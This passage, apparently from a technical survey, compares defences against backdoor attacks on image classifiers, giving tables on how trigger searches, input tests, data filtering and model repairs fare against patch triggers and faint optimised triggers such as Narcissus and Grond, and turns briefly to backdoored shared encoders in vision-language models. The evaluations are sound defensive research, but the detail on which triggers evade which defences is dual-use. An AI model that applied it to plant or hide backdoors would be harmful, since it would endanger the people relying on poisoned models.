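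BTI-DBF (2024) begins with the features that the model uses for ordinary classification. With h(x) for the features of image x, y for its true label and g for the final classification layer, a version of its first step that Xu and Koffas use looks for a feature mask m that

minimises Σ [ L(g(h(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(g(h(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y) ] + λ‖m‖₁

The features that the mask m keeps should be enough to recognise a frog, and the rest should be useless for that. In the second step, the defender trains a generator to alter images so that the kept features stay nearly the same while the others change a lot. The defender treats these alterations as the recovered trigger. This method avoids the separate search for each class that makes Neural Cleanse slow on models with many classes.

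The split between ordinary and backdoor features should be clearest for an arbitrary trigger. An optimised trigger that imitates the target class may use the same features as real images of that class. In Xu and Koffas's analysis, the backdoor features stood out strongly for warping and colour reduction, but less for Narcissus, AdvDoor and their own Grond, which all use faint optimised triggers.

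Xu and Koffas's study covers 12 attacks and 17 defences but doesn't test every attack against every defence. Five of the defences search models for triggers, two test live images, one searches the training set and nine repair the model. The study compares all 12 attacks only on the repair methods, and it runs the five trigger searches on only one attack, Grond.

The next table shows how many backdoored ResNet-18 models each search detected, out of 20 at each poisoning rate on CIFAR-10.

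| Defence | 5% poisoning | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| TABOR | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unicorn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 | 5 | 3 |

None of the searches reliably detects Grond, and even Neural Cleanse's five detections may be partly due to chance. Five of 20 is 25%, close to the 21% of clean models that would exceed the threshold under the bell-curve assumption. The table includes no clean models with which to check this. Unicorn's result is also puzzling, because Xu and Koffas write that it tends to report every class as a target, even in clean models, yet they count no detections. They may not have counted a model when Unicorn flagged every class.

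The results don't show how well these searches would work on a patch or on Narcissus, or how much of Grond's effect on them comes from its trigger rather than its special training procedure. For patches, Xu and Koffas only say, in their review of earlier work, that methods like Neural Cleanse perform well on triggers such as BadNets and Blend.

### Tests on live images

A defender can also test each image before accepting the model's prediction. STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues published in 2019, blends the image with many clean ones and classifies each blend. Blending a clean frog photograph with a truck, a ship or a horse usually produces varying and uncertain predictions. If the image has a strong trigger, the model still classifies the blends as "bird", the attacker's target class.

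STRIP measures this uncertainty with entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. An even split between "frog" and "truck" has an entropy of 1 bit. If the model gives "bird" 99% and divides the rest evenly among nine classes, the entropy is about 0.11 bits. The defender averages the entropy over the blends and flags images with an unusually low average.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image and still dominating after blending. Averaging two images halves the trigger's changes to the pixels. A full-contrast patch fades but stays clearly visible, while a faint trigger drops from 16/255 to 8/255. In the linear example, the faint trigger's effect on the "bird" score falls from 1.93 to 0.96, so the model's predictions on the blends may vary as much as they would for a clean image. But at 48/255 the trigger would still add 2.89 after halving,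 so using a stronger trigger on live inputs could make it easier for STRIP to detect.

SCALE-UP (2023) multiplies all pixel values by 2, 3 and so on, clips them at the maximum and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. A black-and-white patch does not change, because black stays at 0 and white stays at 1, while the rest of the picture becomes brighter and loses detail. Clean images are more likely to change label, so an image whose label never changes is suspicious.

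A faint trigger lacks this advantage. When the defender triples the pixel values, every pixel that started above a third of the maximum turns white and loses its part of the trigger. In darker pixels, the trigger and the photograph's detail both become three times stronger. The model might still predict the same label, but for a different reason than with a patch.

Xu and Koffas tested SCALE-UP, which scales pixel values, and IBD-PSC (2024), which scales the model's parameters. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that each method caught and the percentage of clean images that it wrongly flagged.

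| Attack | SCALE-UP, caught | SCALE-UP, false alarms | IBD-PSC, caught | IBD-PSC, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 81.9 | 32.9 | 100 | 7.9 |
| Blend | 99.3 | 38.7 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Adap-Blend | 68.7 | 19.0 | 54.0 | 11.8 |
| Grond, 5% poisoning | 24.4 | 17.7 | 0 | 10.3 |
| Grond, 0.5% poisoning | 7.1 | 16.2 | 0 | 4.8 |

Both methods detect the patch, but SCALE-UP's false alarms would make it hard to use. If 100 of 100,000 images had the patch, SCALE-UP would catch about 82 of them and wrongly flag almost 33,000 clean images.

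With Grond at 0.5% poisoning, both methods flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. IBD-PSC rated a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one only about 11% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores therefore do differ between the two kinds of image, but in the opposite direction from the one intended, so a defender could use the difference only if she knew which kind of attack to expect.

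### Searching for unusual frequencies

Software can also examine an image without running the suspect model. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, ranging from gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture to alternation at every pixel. Photographs consist mostly of the gradual, low-frequency patterns.

An optimised trigger need not be smooth. An L-infinity budget can allow one pixel to rise by 16 and its neighbour to fall by 16, and the search will produce such a pattern whenever it makes the trigger more effective on the surrogate model. In the earlier example of a row of eight pixels, the alternating pattern was the most effective one on unshifted images. In 2021, Zeng, later the first author of the Narcissus paper, and other colleagues published a detector that exploits such patterns. It converts an image to frequencies and classifies it as clean or altered.

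The detector caught every image with the ordinary Narcissus trigger. Its overall accuracy was 98.34%, so if the test had equal numbers of clean and triggered images, it wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the clean ones. At that rate, a defender cleaning a training set of 50,000 images, 25 of them poisoned, would remove all the poison and discard about 1,660 clean images, which is a small loss. But Zeng and colleagues report that limiting the trigger to low frequencies largely defeats the detector.

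This is the clearest case of a faint trigger being easy to find, and the defender didn't need access to the trigger or the victim's model. A patch's sharp edges also contain high frequencies, but they affect only a small part of the image. The Narcissus tests don't show whether the detector would find a patch as reliably.

### Searching the training set

A defender with the training data can train a model on it and compare the features of images that share a label. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing the features for each label into two clusters. If some images labelled "bird" are really patched frogs and trucks, the model classifies them by the patch rather than by beaks and wings. These images may therefore form a small, separate cluster, which the defender can inspect or remove.

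Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Mądry published in 2018, looks for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. With h for an image's features, h̄ for the class average and v for that direction, each image gets the score

((h − h̄) · v)²

The defender removes the images with the highest scores. The method works if the poisoned images are so far from the others that they determine the direction v.

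Poisoned images are much harder to detect when there are few of them. Suppose a share ρ of the images labelled "bird" are poisoned and differ from the rest by a distance D in one direction. They add ρ(1 − ρ)D² to the variance in that direction. To stand out clearly, this added variance must exceed the largest natural variance among the bird images, which comes from differences in pose, species and background.

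If an attacker adds 300 mislabelled images to 5,000 real birds, ρ is 5.7%, and D has to be more than 4.3 times the natural standard deviation. With 25 Narcissus images among 5,000 birds, ρ is 0.5%, and D has to be more than 14 times the standard deviation. Clean-label images are also likely to differ less from the rest, because they show birds. Dividing the features into two clusters has the same difficulty, since it may separate flying birds from sitting ones instead. Consistent with this, Tajalli and colleagues found that with 0.3% poisoning, the poisoned images formed a partly separate group for the patch but not for Narcissus.

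Other methods are based on how the model learns. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest loss after early training, because models usually learn a patch quickly. Zeng and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 with 25 images poisoned by Narcissus. It isolated 500 images, of which only three were birds and none was poisoned. With 250 poisoned images, it isolated three of them. A random selection of 500 images would include two or three on average, so the method did about as well as chance.

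Confusion training, which Qi, Xie and colleagues published in 2023, trains a model on the suspect data together with clean, randomly labelled images. The random labels stop the model from learning the normal features of a class, such as what a bird looks like. The model can still learn an arbitrary trigger, because none of the randomly labelled images contain it. The defender treats an image as poisoned if the model still predicts its training label.

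Xu and Koffas used CIFAR-10 to test whether defences that search for triggers or poisoned data find them. One attack, Adap-Patch, leaves the correct labels on some triggered images so that they blend in with clean ones.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 5% | 2,500 of 2,500 | 1,568 |
| BadNets patch | 0.5% | 250 of 250 | 5 |
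| BadNets patch | 0.3% | 150 of 150 | 222 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.5% | 160 of 250 | 154 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 86 of 150 | 3,825 |
| Grond | 5% | 2,499 of 2,500 | 671 |
| Grond | 0.5% | 90 of 250 | 6,738 |
| Grond | 0.3% | 29 of 150 | 6,349 |

The patch is easy to find even at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Xu and Koffas attribute the failure on Grond to its trigger, which uses natural features of the target class, birds, so the random labels disrupt both. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the method found nearly every poisoned image at 5%, when half of the target class had the trigger. The small number of poisoned images seems to matter at least as much. Adap-Patch also shows that a visible trigger can be hard to find in the data.

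The comparison also gives the defender access to the poisoned images, which a victim of Grond wouldn't normally have because the attacker controls the training. The results are therefore more informative about what might happen if a data supplier used a similar trigger.

### Removing the trigger from each image

A defender can try to clean a suspicious image instead of rejecting it. Simple methods flip, shrink or compress the image, while others rebuild it with a generative model. A diffusion model, for example, learns to turn noise into realistic images, so it can replace damaged detail with plausible new detail. ZIP, a 2023 method, degrades the whole image to destroy the trigger, then restores the image with a diffusion model.

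Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, try to change only the part that contains the trigger. Their method, TRIM, is black-box, meaning that the defender needs only the model's answers. She doesn't need its weights, its training data or any clean images. It has four steps:

1. A pretrained segmentation network divides the image into regions. TRIM skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because they probably show the main object or the background.
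2. For each remaining region, TRIM makes a copy of the image with that region filled in. On small images, it calculates the new pixels from neighbouring ones. On larger images, it uses Stable Diffusion.
3. The suspect model classifies each copy. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as a possible trigger.
4. TRIM fills in all the suspicious regions of the original image at once, and the model classifies the result.

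TRIM also uses a separate network to summarise each region as a list of numbers. If a region closely resembles one already tested, TRIM reuses the earlier decision instead of filling in the region with Stable Diffusion, which takes almost six seconds. After 1,000 images, TRIM had to fill in only 10% of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

The researchers tested TRIM on ResNet-50 models, normally with 10% poisoning. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

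| Dataset and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 97.2 | 3.3 | 91.3 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10, blended trigger | 100 | 6.1 | 91.0 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, patch with correct labels | 99.0 | 1.2 | 92.0 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10, several separate pieces | 88.2 | 2.0 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10, different trigger for each image | 98.1 | 16.3 | 90.6 | 86.0 |
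| ImageNet-10, BadNets patch | 96.0 | 6.0 | 85.1 | 78.7 |

Across the five attacks in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, TRIM reduced the average ASR from 97.9% to 3.8%. ZIP left it at 35.2% on average, ranging from 3.6% for the blended trigger to 88.2% for the patch with correct labels. TRIM also kept more clean accuracy than ZIP, but still lost about six points. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because filling in part of a clean image, such as one of a frog, can also change the model's prediction.

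On ImageNet-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) across five attacks fell from 78.5% to 5.1%. The starting average is low because one attack had an ASR of only 10.5% without any defence. The average for the other four fell from 95.5% to 4.8%.

The main tests used triggers of 3×3 pixels, although the title implies a range beyond small patches. The blended trigger was therefore apparently a small faded square rather than a picture spread over the whole photograph. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested 7×7 patches, two triggers at once and more varied designs, but no optimised trigger with an L-infinity budget.

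TRIM's design suggests that a faint trigger covering the whole image would be difficult for it to remove. The trigger isn't a separate region, and filling in one small region removes only a little of it. The defender can't simply allow larger regions, because the ASR after cleaning rose from about 2% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 when the researchers removed the size limit. ZIP changes the whole image, so it may suit a faint pattern better, but this study didn't test that either.

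### Results by type of trigger

A dash in the table below marks a combination that none of the tests above covers. The last two columns differ in labels as well as triggers, because the figures for patches come from attacks with false labels, while Narcissus and Grond use correct ones.

| Defence | What it assumes | Result on patches | Result on optimised triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The target class needs an abnormally small mask | Performs well, according to Xu and Koffas | Narcissus: no class flagged. Grond: 8 of 60 models detected |
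| FeatureRE | Triggered images have separate features | – | Grond: 0 of 60 models |
| Unicorn | The trigger is a simple replacement after some transformation | – | Grond: 0 of 60 models |
| BTI-DBF | Backdoor features are separate from ordinary ones | – | Grond: 11 of 60 models |
| STRIP | The trigger dominates blended images | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | The label survives brightening | 82% caught, 33% false alarms | Grond: 7–24% caught, 16–18% false alarms |
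| IBD-PSC | The label survives scaling of the parameters | 100% caught, 8% false alarms | Grond: none caught, 5–10% false alarms |
| Frequency detector | The trigger adds unusual high frequencies | – | Narcissus: 100% caught, about 3% false alarms |
| Activation clustering and spectral signatures | Poisoned images stand out among the features of their class | – | – |
| Isolation by low loss | The model learns poisoned images first | Loss near zero after two epochs at 10% poisoning | Narcissus: 0 of 25 and 3 of 250 poisoned images found |
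| Confusion training | The trigger survives training with random labels | All poisoned images found at 0.3–5% poisoning | Grond: 19% found at 0.3% poisoning, nearly all at 5% |
| TRIM | The trigger lies in regions that each cover at most a quarter of the image | ASR reduced from 97% to 3% on CIFAR-10 | – |

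## Whether defences that repair the model remove the backdoor

A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to remove its effect by changing the model's weights, while trying to keep the model accurate on ordinary images. She can repair any model she distrusts, even without proof of a backdoor. But without the trigger, she can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) afterwards, so she can't tell whether the repair worked.

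Most repairs either remove parts of the network (pruning) or continue its training on clean images (fine-tuning).

### Pruning

Fine-pruning (2018) assumes that a backdoor relies on units that are inactive on clean images, like the neurons in the BadNets traffic-sign detectors that fired only when the trigger was present. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the units with the lowest average output and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. A unit that fires only for a yellow square is removed early, but one that also responds to a feature of clean images, such as wings, is kept.

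Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP, 2021) removes the units most sensitive to noise in the weights, rather than idle ones. To find them, the defender adds noise chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored model, this noise can activate the backdoor even though no image contains the trigger.

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP, 2023) makes the model unlearn clean images and then relearn them. Relearning deactivates units that the ordinary task doesn't need, which helps the defender identify those units.

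Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP, 2022) needs no images at all. It uses channel influence, the limit described earlier on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input, and assumes that backdoor channels have unusually high values. In each layer, CLP removes every channel whose value exceeds

mean + u × standard deviation

with u usually set to 3. The table applies this rule to two invented layers of 16 channels.

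| Channel values | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 1.8, five at 2.0, five at 2.2, one at 6.0 | 2.25 | 0.98 | 5.19 | The channel at 6.0 |
| Five at 1.8, four at 2.0, five at 2.2, two at 6.0 | 2.50 | 1.33 | 6.50 | None |

The channel at 6.0 could turn an input change of 0.1 into an output change of up to 0.6, compared with about 0.2 for the others. The rule removes this channel in the first layer, but in the second, two such channels raise the mean and standard deviation so much that both stay below the threshold. In a layer of ten or fewer channels, even a single outlier can't exceed the threshold. These failures matter less in practice, because the layers of a ResNet-18 have 64 to 512 channels, and strong channels keep each other below the threshold only if they make up about a tenth of the layer.

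A more serious problem is that the rule may remove a channel that the model needs for ordinary images, because it doesn't take into account what the channel does.

### Fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, because training on clean images hardly changes a unit that responds only to the trigger. More specialised methods try to address this.

I-BAU (2022) alternates between finding a harmful perturbation and teaching the model to ignore it. With θ for the model's weights, it aims to

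minimise over θ the maximum over δ of the average L(f(x + δ), y)

In the inner step, the defender searches for a single small change δ that makes the model misclassify many clean images. In the outer step, the defender adjusts the weights so that the model gives the true labels y despite that change. If the search finds something close to the trigger, the model unlearns it.

FT-SAM (2023) builds on the observation that backdoor units tend to have unusually large weights. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model to stay accurate when its weights change slightly. At each step, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. In a backdoored model, this tends to shrink the unusually large weights.

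Feature shift tuning (FST) pushes the model away from its original state during fine-tuning, which is meant to separate ordinary features from backdoor ones. BTI-DBF(U) trains the model to ignore the trigger recovered by the BTI-DBF search. If the search recovers the wrong pattern, the model unlearns that pattern and may keep the backdoor.

### Twelve attacks and nine repairs

Xu and Koffas applied these repairs to ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. They limited the Narcissus trigger to 16/255 in both training and test images, so these results don't depend on tripling its strength. The next two tables show eight of the 12 attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

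| Attack | No repair | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.1 / 100 | 92.4 / 71.7 | 91.6 / 1.1 | 89.0 / 49.0 | 84.0 / 13.8 |
| Blend | 94.4 / 100 | 93.1 / 100 | 93.6 / 0.3 | 90.3 / 0.5 | 94.6 / 58.0 |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 94.3 / 100 | 92.2 / 93.6 | 91.0 / 24.4 | 91.0 / 0.4 | 82.7 / 33.6 |
| WaNet | 93.6 / 99.4 | 93.0 / 4.6 | 91.1 / 0.5 | 91.5 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.2 |
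| BppAttack | 94.2 / 99.9 | 93.4 / 18.9 | 93.0 / 3.0 | 93.4 / 1.9 | 92.2 / 5.8 |
| Adap-Blend | 92.7 / 99.7 | 92.1 / 95.5 | 86.5 / 67.7 | 92.5 / 99.6 | 78.6 / 1.6 |
| AdvDoor | 94.0 / 100 | 93.4 / 98.7 | 91.5 / 28.8 | 89.2 / 6.1 | 90.2 / 44.6 |
| Narcissus | 93.6 / 99.6 | 93.5 / 96.5 | 89.8 / 49.2 | 93.2 / 97.8 | 91.1 / 94.6 |

AdvDoor uses a universal perturbation as its trigger. The fine-tuning repairs started from the same models.

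| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST | BTI-DBF(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 91.1 / 44.0 | 92.0 / 2.8 | 92.6 / 76.0 | 92.4 / 13.1 | 91.3 / 13.1 |
| Blend | 91.6 / 99.6 | 92.5 / 1.7 | 91.8 / 8.8 | 93.4 / 100 | 91.9 / 100 |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 90.3 / 88.5 | 91.5 / 1.9 | 85.9 / 5.1 | 91.8 / 13.1 | 90.7 / 4.4 |
| WaNet | 91.1 / 1.0 | 90.9 / 1.0 | 88.0 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 0.0 | 90.3 / 4.9 |
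| BppAttack | 91.4 / 3.4 | 91.4 / 1.0 | 92.1 / 6.5 | 93.2 / 26.8 | 90.6 / 2.7 |
| Adap-Blend | 92.4 / 98.7 | 91.2 / 22.4 | 85.4 / 37.3 | 90.9 / 1.2 | 89.2 / 7.1 |
| AdvDoor | 91.3 / 68.7 | 92.2 / 1.2 | 89.3 / 17.0 | 91.1 / 100 | 90.3 / 100 |
| Narcissus | 91.7 / 92.9 | 91.8 / 24.0 | 91.5 / 51.7 | 90.1 / 54.2 | 90.9 / 98.1 |

Repairs aimed at the parameters often removed attacks designed to be hidden in the image or the features. The clearest examples are warping and colour reduction, which nearly every repair removed even though they are much harder to see than the patch. The patch survived fine-pruning and I-BAU. These results fit the earlier finding that both faint triggers cause a larger change inside the model than the patch does.

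Xu and Koffas count an attack as defeated if its ASR falls below 60%. By that standard, the repairs succeeded in 84 of the 108 combinations of attack and repair. But a trigger that works half the time can still do harm, and the ASR fell below 10% in only 58 combinations. Narcissus was the only attack that no repair brought below 10%.

Grond, the researchers' own attack, also uses a universal perturbation and withstood these repairs better than the other 12.

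The researchers also tested three of the repairs on larger problems. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, for German traffic signs and for ImageNet200, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and attack | No repair | FT-SAM | I-BAU | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, BadNets patch | 100 | 0.5 | 29.2 | 0.5 |
| Traffic signs, AdvDoor | 100 | 32.3 | 38.2 | 66.4 |
| Traffic signs, Narcissus | 97.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 | 97.6 |
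| ImageNet200, BadNets patch | 91.0 | 2.2 | 26.1 | 64.9 |
| ImageNet200, AdvDoor | 100 | 98.9 | 61.3 | 100 |
| ImageNet200, Narcissus | 81.3 | 83.4 | 56.2 | 86.4 |

FT-SAM, the most effective repair on CIFAR-10, did nothing against either optimised trigger on ImageNet200. Its default settings had reduced clean accuracy there to 46.5%, so the researchers shortened the fine-tuning to 25 epochs. They argue that this didn't weaken the defence, because FT-SAM usually converged within 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. But that result doesn't show how long FT-SAM needs on a larger dataset, and the patch may be easier to remove in 25 epochs than the optimised triggers are.

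### Narcissus and the features of the target class

Zeng and colleagues had already tested Narcissus against fine-pruning and I-BAU. Unlike Xu and Koffas, they poisoned only 25 training images and made the trigger three times stronger at test time.

Fine-pruning barely weakened the backdoor. With the best settings, the attack success rate fell from 97.1% to 90.8%, overall accuracy from 95.3% to 95.0% and accuracy on birds from 93.4% to 92.6%. When the researchers tried a higher learning rate to remove more of the backdoor, the model did no better than random guessing.

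I-BAU worked better, but inconsistently. Zeng and its other developers report that it removes most earlier attacks of this kind in a single round, but Narcissus kept some of its effect after 100 rounds. Over successive rounds, the perturbations that I-BAU found began to show recognisable parts of real objects. These parts were clearer, and accuracy fell further, with one of the two optimisers.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that their trigger is as persistent as the genuine features of the target class. If the model recognises the trigger partly with units it also uses to recognise birds, a defender can't remove those units without reducing its accuracy on birds. Fine-pruning would also leave them in place, because clean bird photographs activate them.

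The third defence tested was Anti-Backdoor Learning. This method isolates the training images with the lowest loss, then reverses the gradient for them so that the model unlearns what it learned from them. The table shows clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10, in per cent, before and after the unlearning.

| Poisoned images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
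| 0 | 89.4 | 85.5 | – | – |
| 25 | 89.5 | 83.3 | 100 | 98.5 |
| 250 | 89.4 | 75.3 | 100 | 100 |

Nearly all of the isolated images were clean, so the unlearning damaged what the model had learned from clean data and left the backdoor almost intact. This result provides little evidence about whether the trigger resembles a bird, because the method isolated too few poisoned images to unlearn the backdoor.

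### Does removing the trigger have to cost accuracy?

Xu and Koffas's results contradict the strongest form of Zeng and colleagues' explanation, that removing the trigger would inevitably hurt accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut the ASR of Narcissus from 99.6% to 24.0% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.9 points but left the ASR at 92.9%. Most of the accuracy loss therefore probably came from fine-tuning on a small set of images, and removing much of the backdoor lowered accuracy little or no further.

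The explanation could still hold if the loss in accuracy was concentrated in birds. Xu and Koffas report only overall accuracy, and birds are a tenth of the test images, so a loss confined to birds would have lowered accuracy on that class by 18 points. A proper test would measure accuracy on the target class after each repair, as Zeng and colleagues did for fine-pruning.

The poisoning rates also differ a lot. In the feature measurements described earlier, the poisoned images formed a separate group at 5% but not at 0.3%. A model trained on the trigger thousands of times may develop units specifically for it, which a defender can remove with less loss of accuracy than units the model also uses to recognise birds. FT-SAM might do worse against 25 poisoned images, but neither study tested this.

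Other results suggest that pointing towards the target class isn't enough to make a trigger hard to remove. FT-SAM reduced AdvDoor's ASR to 1.2% on CIFAR-10. On a different convolutional network, it cut the ASR of a universal perturbation aimed at the target class from 96.8% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Xu and Koffas also used a small picture of a car as the trigger for the class "automobile", leaving the labels correct. That trigger contains real features of the class, but FT-SAM still lowered its ASR from 74.6% to 9.4%. They suggest that one picture of a car doesn't represent the class well enough.

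The results better support a weaker version of the explanation, that shared features may make optimised triggers harder to remove. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus resisted more of the repairs than any of the other 11 attacks. On traffic signs and ImageNet200, FT-SAM removed the patch far more completely than either optimised trigger. These experiments don't isolate the effect of shared features.

Even a perfect repair might leave whatever effect the trigger has on a clean model. Without the clean-model control, the 24.0% that remained after FT-SAM could result from an incomplete repair or from a weakness that clean models also have.

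### Reconstructing the trigger's effect on the features

A defender who knew the trigger could measure which channels react to it and prune those. Xu and Koffas did this for ten attacks and always found a cut-off that removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. Finding the right channels without the trigger is difficult.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, try to estimate the trigger's effect from clean images. They work with the features just before the final layer. For each class t, they look for the smallest shift s that would move the features of every clean image into that class:

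minimise ½‖s‖₂² subject to (wₜ − wⱼ) · (h(x) + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image x and every other class j

As before, h(x) stands for the features of image x. The final layer's weights for class t are wₜ, so each condition requires class t to score at least as high as class j after the shift.

With 2,500 clean images and ten classes, there are 22,500 conditions. But a shift that works for the image on which "frog" leads "bird" by the most also works for the others, so only the hardest image for each rival class is needed. That leaves nine conditions, and a standard solver finds the exact answer.

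Suppose "bird" is the only rival class to "frog". If "frog" leads by at most 6 and the difference between the two classes' weights has length 2, the smallest shift has length 6/2 = 3. If poisoning has moved the boundary so that the largest lead is 3, the smallest shift has length 1.5.

The defender compares the lengths of the shifts for all classes, much as Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes, and suspects a class with an unusually short shift. On CIFAR-10, the target class's shift was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the mean length for the six attacks tested, while the shortest shift in a clean model was 1.48 below. The threshold was 2 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but 3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where the shortest shift in a clean model was 2.45 below the mean. A defender with a new dataset would have to choose a threshold without known backdoored models to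 test it on.

She then fine-tunes the model to give the right label for each clean image both with and without the shift s:

minimise Σ [ L(g(h(x)), y) + β L(g(h(x) + s), y) ]

Here g is the final layer, and β sets the weight of the second term. If s resembles the trigger's effect, the model should now classify an image of a frog with the trigger as "frog".

Iwahana and colleagues justify the method by arguing that a trigger designed to change the image only slightly also changes the features only slightly. That argument is doubtful, since Tajalli and colleagues found that warping causes a larger internal change than the patch. But the shift may only need to point in roughly the right direction, and it resembled the real change in Iwahana and colleagues' tests.

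The next table compares the method with earlier repairs, using results averaged over six attacks at 10% poisoning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, both in per cent. Shared adversarial unlearning, like I-BAU, trains the model to withstand adversarial perturbations.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 / 99.7 | 94.2 / 99.0 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
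| Fine-pruning | 93.5 / 19.6 | 94.8 / 65.4 | 91.4 / 13.6 |
| ANP | 89.9 / 49.3 | 84.2 / 59.4 | 33.8 / 25.0 |
| CLP | 75.7 / 29.3 | 80.8 / 52.0 | 50.4 / 9.8 |
| FT-SAM | 92.9 / 2.0 | 94.6 / 34.1 | 90.3 / 6.5 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 90.0 / 1.1 | 92.9 / 0.1 | 88.2 / 2.6 |
| Reconstructed changes | 92.2 / 2.4 | 93.9 / 2.4 | 89.4 / 1.7 |

The new method combines a low ASR with high accuracy more consistently than any other in the table, though FT-SAM did slightly better on both measures with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The patch backdoor was also hard to remove, with an ASR of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 after repair with the new method.

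The six attacks include LIRA, whose faint trigger is trained jointly with the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the new method reduced LIRA's success rate to 0.1%, and fine-pruning and FT-SAM reduced it to 0.5% or less. This is further evidence that a backdoor with an optimised trigger doesn't necessarily survive repair. The six attacks didn't include Narcissus, which would have been the most relevant test of the new method.

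The two studies sometimes report very different results for the same repair. Xu and Koffas found that CLP removed WaNet on CIFAR-10 and left accuracy at 91.5%. In Iwahana and colleagues' test, accuracy fell to 10.2% and the ASR was 100%, so the model must have been giving the target label to nearly every image. On traffic signs, FT-SAM reduced the patch's ASR to 0.5% in the first study and left it at 100% in the second. Differences in the poisoning rate, the patch or the amount of clean data could be responsible. A repair's success in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

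One repair can also undo another. Iwahana and colleagues used their reconstructed changes to prune the model instead, which reduced the patch's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 37.7%. Fine-tuning the pruned model on clean images to recover accuracy then brought the ASR back to 100%.

### What each repair costs

The table averages Xu and Koffas's CIFAR-10 results over all 12 attacks. Without repair, the average ASR was 98.8%.

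| Repair | Clean images used | Accuracy lost, in points | ASR afterwards, in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 2,500 | 0.9 | 56.3 |
| ANP | 500 | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| CLP | 0 | 2.0 | 22.7 |
| RNP | 500 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 500 | 2.0 | 42.7 |
| FT-SAM | 500 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| I-BAU | 500 | 4.2 | 28.4 |
| FST | 500 | 2.1 | 30.7 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 2,500 | 3.4 | 38.0 |

FT-SAM had the lowest ASR and reduced accuracy less than any repair except fine-pruning. CLP is the only option here for someone who has downloaded a model and has no suitable images, but its accuracy loss is unpredictable, as the ResNet-50 results show.

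The number of clean images matters most when there are many classes. With 5% of the traffic-sign training set, Iwahana and colleagues' method kept average accuracy at 93.9%. With 1%, about nine images per class, accuracy fell to 70.2%, although the attack success rate was zero. On CIFAR-10, where 1% gives 50 images per class, accuracy was still 90.6%.

All of these repairs need the model's weights, so someone who can only send images to a model over the internet can't use them. Anti-Backdoor Learning needs no clean images, but it does need the training data and control over training. It also lowered accuracy by almost four points when the training set contained no poison.

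A defender can measure only clean accuracy, not the ASR, so she may choose a repair that leaves the backdoor working. For the Narcissus model on CIFAR-10, CLP left higher accuracy than FT-SAM (93.2% against 91.8%) but also a much higher ASR (97.8% against 24.0%).

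## Whether the comparison holds for vision-language and generative models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Many newer systems describe a picture in words, generate pictures or control a robot. These systems have no target class, so the attacker chooses another goal, such as making the model describe every triggered photograph as showing a cat on a rug. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of triggered inputs for which the attack achieves this goal, though the exact definition varies between studies.

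Many of these systems also share components. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, usually combines an image encoder that turns a picture into features, a language model that writes the answer, and a small network that connects the two. Developers often download a pretrained encoder and leave its weights unchanged, so one backdoored encoder can end up in many products.

### A faint trigger in a shared encoder

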